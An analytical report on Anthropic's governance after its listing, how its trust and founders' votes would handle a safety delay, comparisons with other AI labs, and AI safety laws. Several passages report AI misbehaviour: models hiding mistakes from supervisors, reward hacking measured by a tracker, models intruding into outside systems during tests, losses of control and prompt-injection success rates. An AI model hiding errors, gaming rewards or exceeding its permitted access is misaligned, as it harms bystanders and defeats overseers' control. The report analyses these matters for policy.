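The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but its power over the board has allowed an executive to help oversee nominations. The two members of the board's safety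 and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has long experience of a heavily regulated industry, but neither man is an AI researcher.

### How the trust can lose its power

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and kept a way to end it. Its 2023 account describes "failsafe" provisions that let large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-compiled reference page, one way to make such changes before November 2025 required 75 per cent of a defined set of votes, and another required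 majorities of the founders' stock and the investors' preferred stock.

The listing seems to have moved this power towards insiders. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the people best placed to do so work at the company the trust is supposed to check. That power would explain why employees have a class of stock that pays nothing and carries votes on only a few matters.

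According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' control can end if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days. That starts a 450-day transition, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The two periods total about 18 months, although the Los Angeles Times puts the wait at about three years. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would keep its majority and no longer face a founders' bloc.

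Investors have more reason to enforce some of the trust's duties than others. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who advised the company, explains that Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, as can stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* at first treated this as a loophole, then passed on advice its author had not verified that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. Even so, investors have a reason to sue trustees who block a profitable release by exceeding their powers, but hardly any to sue those who fail to read a safety report.

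### A six-month delay, step by step

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that should add $5 billion of revenue a quarter. Its testers find that the model sometimes hides mistakes from the people supervising it and ask for six months to fix the problem, which would cost $10 billion in revenue. (The case and its figures are invented.) Dario Amodei, the chief executive, decides first, and he prefers to release the model now with extra monitoring.

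The trustees may hear of the disagreement, because Anthropic sends them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before a release, and they can ask for an outside review. But they have to act through the board and cannot order the delay themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* uses the prospectus to confirm that they cannot dismiss Amodei either.

The board can order the delay and dismiss a chief executive who refuses to carry it out. The four directors elected by the trust can outvote the other three to impose the delay, but only if none of the four sides with Amodei. The trust can then replace a director who does, though the new director would not have to follow the trust's instructions. Delaware law would require her to balance the stockholders' $10 billion against the danger to everyone else, and would give her wide latitude to choose either way. Anthropic could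 also release the model before the trustees found a replacement.

If the delay wins, the founders' votes do not help Amodei, because they control only the three seats he already has. He would need employees to join the founders in overruling the trust. Some employees would probably agree with the testers. But employees also own shares, and the listing terms prevented them from selling most of these for up to 180 days. A delay during that period would reduce wealth they could not yet turn into cash. At OpenAI in 2023, nine in ten employees signed a letter backing their chief executive against the board, and Anthropic's employees would have votes as well.

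Public stockholders make no decisions in this dispute. They can sell their shares or sue, but Delaware's public benefit corporation law makes such a suit very hard to win. Even an outsider who offered twice the share price could not take control without the founders' agreement.

Suppose instead that Amodei wants the delay and investors want the release. He can delay, and investors can do little about it as long as the board supports him. Anthropic's structure therefore protects a cautious chief executive from investors much better than it protects the public from an incautious one.

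### What investors were told, and what they paid

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the company's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, even if the share price suffers. It also warned that the trust and the founders, whose votes do not depend on how much of the company they own, may have different interests from other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

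Such warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice profit. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from investors who later claim that it misled them, and warning that the company may give up profit does not oblige it to do so. The warnings still have some practical value, because a stockholder who sues over a costly delay will have to explain why she ignored them. thezvi thinks the company plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to have a great mission while sounding like a normal business.

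Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at the Fletcher School at Tufts University, observes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic describes harm to the public mainly as something that might cost the company money. The filing also lists the company's candour about the dangers of AI as a risk, because its statements could be used against it in court. Chakravorti acknowledges that prospectuses are written this way, but he also finds that Anthropic's separate disclosures about its public benefit describe effort rather than results. Neither the filing nor those disclosures show whether the company has made anyone safer.

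Anthropic warned in a risk factor that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. An insurer that covered this risk would charge more for reckless conduct and might insist on inspections. Without one, the public loses an outside inspector with a financial stake in preventing a catastrophe, and Anthropic still cannot lose more than it is worth.

Investors were not deterred, and Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its target range of $70 to $78, and sold 956 million of them, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The founders sold another 23 million. A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia added $26 billion, bringing the total to more than $107 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed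 at $97.17. The widely reported valuation of $2 trillion used prices near the opening and counted stock that employees had not yet received. Existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

Other things being equal, buyers who feared large sacrifices for safety would have paid less. Perhaps the actual buyers expected caution to be profitable, or expected little caution. Many had no view, because index funds buy whatever enters an index. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds will take up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year.

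The founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 10 per cent fall would cost them about $15 billion on paper. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. If they keep that promise, they would lose about $3 billion themselves and the causes they support would lose the rest. Like OpenAI's foundation, they therefore have a charitable reason to want a higher share price, in addition to their selfish one.

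Anthropic's suppliers may put more pressure on it than its stockholders do. By November it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic would still have to make most of the payments during a six-month delay, because neither the trust nor the founders' votes can release it from a contract. It can afford such a delay for now, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing. Long delays will be harder in later years if revenue does not grow as fast as the commitments.

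### The promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The company originally promised to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that promise with a commitment to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

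Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said publicly that halting its training would not have helped anyone. The newsletter Transformer headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses*. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes an older criticism. It argues that Anthropic's early writings committed it to push for pauses if the evidence turned bad, but that it never specified how it would decide to stop. The post also argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety policies do.

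The new condition has some logic. If a developer with a six-month lead pauses for three months, the world's most advanced AI arrives three months later, whereas a pause by a developer that trails its rivals does not delay it. But a developer in the lead also loses the least by pausing, since it will still be ahead afterwards. Anthropic kept the commitment for the situation in which it would lose the least, and Anthropic itself judges whether that situation has arrived.

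Commercial interest alone would explain the change. A promise to stop is easy to keep while dangerous capabilities are years away, and much harder once they are close and rivals are equally advanced. An ordinary firm would drop the promise at the same point, and would probably give the same reason. The reason may still be sincere, since pausing while rivals continue is a real problem for any developer, but the change gives outsiders no evidence that the charter made a difference.

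The trust did not prevent the rewrite of the safety policy. Anthropic consults the trustees on changes to the policy before the board approves them, and no public objection from the trustees has emerged. They may have accepted the argument about competitors. The rewrite also weakened a safeguard for staff. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an anonymous channel through which employees can report breaches of the policy. An employee could once have used it to report that Anthropic was training a model without adequate safeguards, but might now also have to show that the company had a significant lead over competitors.

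### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In the same week, Anthropic refused a demand from the American government at considerable risk to itself. It had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Amodei until Friday, February 27, to agree.

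Amodei refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can stop military contractors from using a supplier's products in their defense work. Anthropic sued. Its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked most of the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

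Amodei's stated reasons were that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. Pentagon officials replied that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own conditions. Critics on the other side could object that the exceptions were narrow, since Anthropic had been willing to do most other work for the military and intelligence agencies, and its limit on surveillance covered only Americans.

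The contract was small. Even if the whole $200 million had been due in 2026, it would have been about 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. The refusal also brought good publicity, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. A company that markets itself as trustworthy might have calculated that giving in would drive away customers and researchers, and that this would hurt it more than losing the contract.

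That calculation looks better in hindsight than it did in February. Before Amodei answered, Hegseth had threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and nobody could be sure that large customers with military business would stay. An ordinary board might well have accepted the Pentagon's wording and relied on the law to prevent the worst uses. It is hard to measure how much Anthropic's insistence achieved, because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours and said that its terms excluded the same uses. The refusal is still the best evidence that Anthropic will risk a large loss for a principle.

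The dispute is weaker evidence of the trust's influence. Amodei made and defended the decision in public, and a founder who controlled an ordinary company could have done the same. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and it signed. The dispute was about what customers may do with a model, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy covers whether the model is safe to build and release, and a company can be strict about the first and lax about the second. The trust is also meant to stop stockholders from pushing the company towards profit, but here the pressure came from a government.

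### The halts in August

On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These simulated tasks train a model by rewarding success, and a badly designed one can teach it to break rules. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into three real organisations' systems during tests.

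The company described the halts as time to improve its alignment and security work. They were more specific than a promise in a prospectus, because staff had to stop doing something useful. But sceptics have reason to see them as fixes made after something went wrong, since they covered the activities that had failed or looked most likely to, and Anthropic could continue its other training. As thezvi notes, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but it will not slow down alone.

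Any firm whose products had just broken into three organisations would have had commercial reasons to stop the tests responsible. Another intrusion could have brought lawsuits, alarmed customers and damaged a listing less than three months away. OpenAI, which had a different structure, halted some of its own work in the same month after a worse incident. Any large cost from Anthropic's halts is not evident in its revenue, which grew 47 per cent in the third quarter. Growth was slower than before, but thezvi attributes this to dissatisfaction with some of Anthropic's models, strong competition from OpenAI and possibly the season, and does not mention the halts.

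Anthropic began the halts after the damage had occurred, and it has not credited the trust for them. They could have been stronger evidence if managers had ordered them before anything went wrong, or if the trustees had insisted on them over managers' objections.

### Too little control for investors, or for the trust

After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the trust, disagreed. She told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat, although TheWrap expected the structure to be more stable than OpenAI's. Israel had an interest in reassuring people about his company, and Hadfield's view fits the rules better,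 since four directors can still dismiss a chief executive whom the staff admire.

Those who worry about investors, including Fried and Reiter, argue that nobody with money at stake can discipline the board. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, writes that stockholders can do "nothing" if management is not up to the job. This complaint is not very strong when made on behalf of investors. They could read the warnings and decide not to buy, while bystanders who might be hurt by Anthropic's models had no such choice.

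The complaint is stronger when made on behalf of the public, because investors sometimes push for more safety. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, whose activist stockholders tried for years to bring up its policies at annual meetings. The company resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Anthropic's founders could ignore similar activists just as easily, because their votes let them overrule investors who want to stop a reckless release as well as those who want to force one.

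Critics who call the trust weak have the better case so far. The trustees can elect a majority of the board, which is real power and more than most earlier critics expected. Yet there is no public evidence that they changed a decision in the policy rewrite, the Pentagon dispute or the August halts. They may have agreed with the founders each time, or settled disagreements in private, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's did for two decades. Their backgrounds may also be a reason. Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, made his career in global health, and thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical expertise have to rely on the company's reports, and will find it hard to tell four directors that its researchers are wrong.

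Hiltzik asks what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to use their majority. The outcome would probably depend on the employees. If staff sided with the trustees, the founders could not overrule them and would struggle to run the company, but if staff sided with the founders, the trustees could lose all their powers. Trustees who know this may avoid confrontations they would lose, which makes a public crisis like OpenAI's less likely but also helps the founders get their way.

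## Chartered labs compared with Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic may still be safer than companies without a charter, even though nobody can identify a decision that a trustee or foundation director changed. A charter could work less visibly, through the people it attracts or the promises they feel bound to make. Google and Meta have never had a charter, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had one for about thirteen months.

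### xAI's time as a benefit corporation

xAI was formed on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal. The Future of Life Institute says xAI first registered as an ordinary for-profit company, amended its charter in April 2023 to become a benefit corporation, and ended that status in May 2024. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* incorrectly reported that the company had incorporated with a public purpose.

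xAI's charter committed it to "a material positive impact on society and the environment". This wording comes from the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, which gives every benefit corporation in the state the same general purpose and does not mention AI. Nevada has stricter reporting rules than Delaware. A benefit corporation must publish an assessment of its social performance every year, using a standard written by an independent body, but it applies the standard itself and needs no audit. Directors and holders of 2 per cent of a class of shares can sue over the purpose, but the company does not have to pay damages for failing to pursue it. The statute's list of permitted plaintiffs does not include Nevada's attorney general, although the Future of Life Institute once wrote that the attorney general can sue.

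To drop its public-benefit status, xAI needed two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares. That is a high threshold, but only stockholders could vote, and the public-benefit purpose might have reduced their profits. If xAI's financial year was the calendar year, its first public report was due in late April 2024, a few weeks before it gave up the status, though the timing could be a coincidence.

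Few outsiders noticed that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. The company still called itself a Nevada benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI in November 2024, and again in court in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute listed it as one in the summer of 2025. If specialists could not tell for a year that the public-benefit duty had ended, the duty probably had little visible effect on the company while it lasted.

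xAI's later record doesn't show much about the charter either. Its chatbot, Grok, began reaching users in November 2023, so there were only about six months in which xAI had both a product and a public purpose. About a year and a half after dropping the purpose, it ranked fourth of eight developers on the institute's safety index, ahead of Meta, as Fortune (2025) reported. It fell to seventh of nine, with a failing grade, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

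Much else had changed in between. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, and that regulators were scrutinizing it because Grok had spread sexualized images. The decline seems better explained by the shortage of money, which was predicted to reduce safety effort, than by the loss of a charter two years earlier.

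### What the AI Safety Index rewards

The latest edition of the Index, from July 2026, covers 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence available by June 3. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero), and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades. The table gives the overall result and three of the six domain grades.

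| Developer | Public-benefit charter | Overall grade (score) | Governance and accountability | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | No | C (2.01) | C- | C+ | C |
| Meta | No | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | No | D- (0.88) | F | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- |
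| xAI | Until May 2024 | F (0.65) | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The two developers with charters came first and second, but part of the score depends on the charter itself. One of the four governance indicators, "Company Structure & Mandate", covers enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, and the Future of Life Institute gives PBC status as an example. If reviewers weighted the four equally, this indicator would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall score, or less than 0.2 points. That is too little to explain Anthropic's lead of 0.65 over Google, but it could explain much of OpenAI's lead of 0.27. OpenAI probably gained less than this, because its governance grade was only slightly better than Google's.

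Published promises count for much more. The safety-frameworks domain grades what developers have written about managing risk. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, yet they scored above zero in that domain, partly because they had signed commitments. In the information-sharing domain, five of the ten indicators concern voluntary steps such as signing a pledge or answering the institute's survey. xAI skipped the survey in 2026 for the first time since the first edition.

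Only the two chartered labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish a dedicated whistleblowing policy, but Google's policy scored about the same as theirs for quality. The institute, which based its scores partly on answers to its survey, gave Anthropic 5.7 out of ten, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4.

The risk-assessment and current-harms domains depend less on promises. The first covers tests that developers have carried out, and the second covers safety benchmarks, incidents and the handling of military work. OpenAI and Google received the same grade as each other in each domain. Reviewers marked both companies down for lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to self-harm and deaths. Anthropic matched them on risk assessment and did better on current harms, so only one chartered lab came out ahead of Google, and by less than the overall scores suggest.

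Even these domains depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute says it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The grades also don't reflect OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, because the cut-off was in June.

The Future of Life Institute says it hopes the Index's visible comparisons will create reputational pressure on developers to improve. But a developer can also seek a better grade by publishing a longer framework, which is cheaper than running more tests, so the Index creates another opening for compliance substitution.

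The reviewers' comments on promises that are hard to keep are more useful than the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlights their finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development. All four had also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Labs with and without charters backed away from these commitments when keeping them would have made it harder to compete or win contracts.

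One difference in the governance comments is that a body outside management can stop a release at OpenAI, but apparently not at Google or Meta. Reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of its executives, and Meta's framework gives its board no specified power over releases. OpenAI's executives can override the company's internal safety advisers, but the Foundation's safety committee can still stop a release, and its chair has testified that the committee twice asked for a delay. Google and Meta may delay models as often as OpenAI does, but for commercial reasons.

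Another ranking offers less evidence that the charters make a difference. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score what developers disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and model use. IBM, which has no public-benefit charter, scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 edition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored in the middle, and xAI scored 14. Anthropic appears much more open about catastrophic risk than about what went into its models.

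### Tests of the models themselves

Outside tests avoid some of these problems because they measure what a model does. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and two of Anthropic's newest models did so 4.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

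These gaps are large, but Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so its score may understate how well Google's best models would do. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs the safety committee at OpenAI's foundation. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed some of its new benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia, whose models did badly in the tracker, so working with Gray Swan did not guarantee a good result.

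The ranking changed on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Two Google models did best. Attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind.

An ordinary company has reasons to prevent both faults. A coding assistant that falsely reports fixing a program fails the customer who paid for it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been competing for those customers. Their low rates of reward hacking may therefore owe more to competition than to their charters. Tests of harm to bystanders would be better evidence of the charters' effect, because customers have little reason to pay for that protection. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but iAfrica does not break that result down by company.

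### Who reported the intrusions

The intrusions of 2026 harmed bystanders. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and at the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Meta's models have also entered outside systems during tests, so this kind of failure has happened at developers with and without a charter.

Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting its own failures, but it was partly responding to outside pressure. OpenAI's announcement ten days earlier had given all developers a reason to search their records, and journalists a reason to ask what they had found. Anthropic was also less than four months from selling shares to the public, and hiding a known intrusion from investors would have been legally dangerous. A company without a public-benefit charter would have had the same reason to disclose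 before a listing.

A delay before disclosure can also have different causes. A lab with poor monitoring might take three months to discover an intrusion and announce it the next day, while a secretive lab might discover one in a day and keep quiet for three months. OpenAI's delay over Hugging Face was largely a failure of monitoring. Ranking the labs on candour would require the dates of intrusion, discovery and disclosure for Meta and Google as well.

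Companies without charters can also admit problems with their models. The Index's reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with properly handling an incident in which one of its models acted without permission. They also found that Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

Comparing counts of reported intrusions would be even less fair than comparing dates. If one lab's models entered outside systems 20 times in a year, a careful search by its staff might find 16 of the cases. If another lab's models did so 60 times but its staff found only 12, the second lab would report fewer intrusions despite having three times as many. A charter that leads staff to search harder can therefore make a lab safer while making its public record worse.

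### What nine companies can and cannot show

The two chartered companies rank first and second among the nine in the Index. Two companies picked at random would have a one in 36 chance of taking those places, but this is weaker evidence for charters than it appears because companies choose whether to adopt them. Anthropic's founders chose both its charter and its large safety programme, and they might have run much the same programme in an ordinary company. Researchers who care about safety also choose where to work, so a chartered company can have careful staff even if its charter has no effect on anyone after they arrive.

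The nine companies differ in other ways that affect safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the Index's risk-assessment domain, and all three can afford large testing programmes. Among those three, two charters assigned at random would have a one-in-three chance of falling on the top two companies, so the ranking is very weak evidence that charters matter. Capability complicates the comparison further. If a weak model doesn't break into other people's computers, it may simply be unable to. Google also has a large, profitable business that an accident could damage, which gives it a commercial reason to be careful that a young company may lack.

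The labs also influence one another. If Anthropic's charter leads it to publish a good safety framework and Google copies it, both become safer, and the gap between them understates the charter's effect. A lab can also weaken standards at other labs. One of the Index's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. A charter that raised and then lowered everyone's standards could have a large effect without ever producing a difference between the labs.

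A fair comparison would start with companies that did not choose their own legal form. For example, a legislature might require some developers to adopt a charter and exempt others for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's 2025 agreement comes closer to this than most changes, since two attorneys general demanded parts of it. But it involved only one company, and the models, the competition and the public mood also changed during the following year.

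It would also need many more decisions. In an earlier hypothetical example, a charter cut the share of dangerous releases a developer attempts from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to observe about 3,200 releases each from chartered and ordinary developers. If the charter halved the rate to 5 per cent, they would still need more than 400 from each group. The leading labs release perhaps a few major models a year, and those from one lab are not independent of one another.

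With so few releases, the quality of the records matters more. The same outside testers would have to examine comparable models from every lab before release, and every lab would have to search its logs the same way and report its findings on the same timetable. Researchers would also need to know which releases each company delayed or cancelled, what the delay cost and who insisted on it. They would learn the most about a charter from those decisions, but companies rarely publish them.

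## Laws that bind developers to their own published safety plans

Safety statutes apply regardless of a company's charter, so they cover Google, Meta and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The main ones so far require each developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing its most serious risks, but let the developer decide much of what the plan contains.

### What California requires

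In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, California's first attempt to regulate the largest AI models, and asked a group of experts for a better approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed the bill that followed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

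The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, describes as those with at least $500 million in revenue.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles ten subjects, such as recognising dangerous capabilities, protecting models from theft and managing the risks of models it uses internally. The statute mostly lets the developer decide how to handle each subject. For example, a developer has to describe how it uses outside testers, but the law does not say how often it must use them. The developer must comply with its published framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

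The framework covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

Developers publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers include a summary of their risk assessments. They also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, according to a state Legislature analysis of the bill's amendments.

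Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and most kinds count only if they involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

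It is unclear whether the July attack on Hugging Face had to be reported. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were being tested, although for hacking rather than deception. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that the state says it admitted, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many such incidents could fall outside the reporting duty, even though they are the warnings a regulator would most want.

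The law also forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the statute. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed, so an outside tester who finds a problem may have less protection than an employee doing the same work.

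Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. A developer can incur them by publishing nothing, hiding an incident, making a materially false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework.

### Europe sets a higher minimum, and New York follows California

The European Union's AI Act itself specifies more of what developers must do. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The provider must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

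A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories write their own safety frameworks, as developers do in California, but the Code tells them much more about what to put in. They have to examine four risks:

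- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control over a model.

Providers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable search. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Commission by other means.

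New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and after amendments it largely follows California's law. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### When a firm gains by promising less

California penalizes developers for breaking their own published safety commitments, which gives them a reason to make fewer. Whether this makes anyone less safe depends on whether developers would have made and kept those commitments without the law.

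Suppose a developer is considering a public promise to have outsiders test every major model. In this example, with invented figures, the promise would earn it $2 million worth of trust from customers and officials. There is a 20 per cent chance that the test would delay an important release, which would cost $12 million. Without a law binding it to the promise, the developer could skip the test and lose $5 million from bad publicity. It would therefore make the promise, because the $2 million gain exceeds the expected loss of $1 million (20 per cent of $5 million), and then skip the test if it would delay the release.

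Now suppose the law raises the cost of a broken promise to $15 million, counting fines, lawyers and the embarrassment of an official finding. Keeping the promise for $12 million is now cheaper than breaking it, so its expected cost is 20 per cent of $12 million, or $2.4 million. That is more than the $2 million the promise brings in, so the developer does not make it and skips the test when it is inconvenient. The public is no less safe, because the developer would have broken the promise anyway.

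If customers care enough to make the promise worth $3 million, the developer makes it and keeps it, so the law has improved safety.

The law does harm when it deters a developer from making a promise it would have kept. If the delay costs only $4 million, a developer would make the promise and keep it even without the law, because breaking it would bring $5 million of bad publicity. But suppose the law also exposes the developer to $1.5 million in expected legal costs from disputes over what its words mean, even when it behaves well. The promise then has an expected cost of $2.3 million, more than the $2 million it brings in, so the developer drops it and no longer has a reason to accept the delay.

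| Delay costs | Promise is worth | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $2 million | Promises, then skips the costly test | Promises nothing and skips the test |
| $12 million | $3 million | Promises, then skips the costly test | Promises and tests |
| $4 million | $2 million, with $1.5 million of legal costs under the law | Promises and tests | Promises nothing and skips the test |

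Vague wording such as "where appropriate" can let a developer escape a duty, but it also creates legal risk for a developer acting in good faith, because the meaning of its promise is open to dispute. A statutory minimum reduces the problem because a developer can't save money by leaving out something the law requires of everyone.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI now has two documents about the same dangers. It wrote its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, as a voluntary policy. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework that the European Code requires. Violating the governance framework can therefore lead directly to penalties under SB 53.

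Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. Two of the five people who signed its review work for Encode, which a California Legislature analysis lists as one of SB 53's three sponsors, so they have an interest in seeing the law taken seriously. The review is mostly right, but it leaves out the places where the newer document covers more.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
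|---|---|---|
| Halting development | Halt at the "Critical" level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No order to halt; a model with acceptable risks "may be approved for continued development" |
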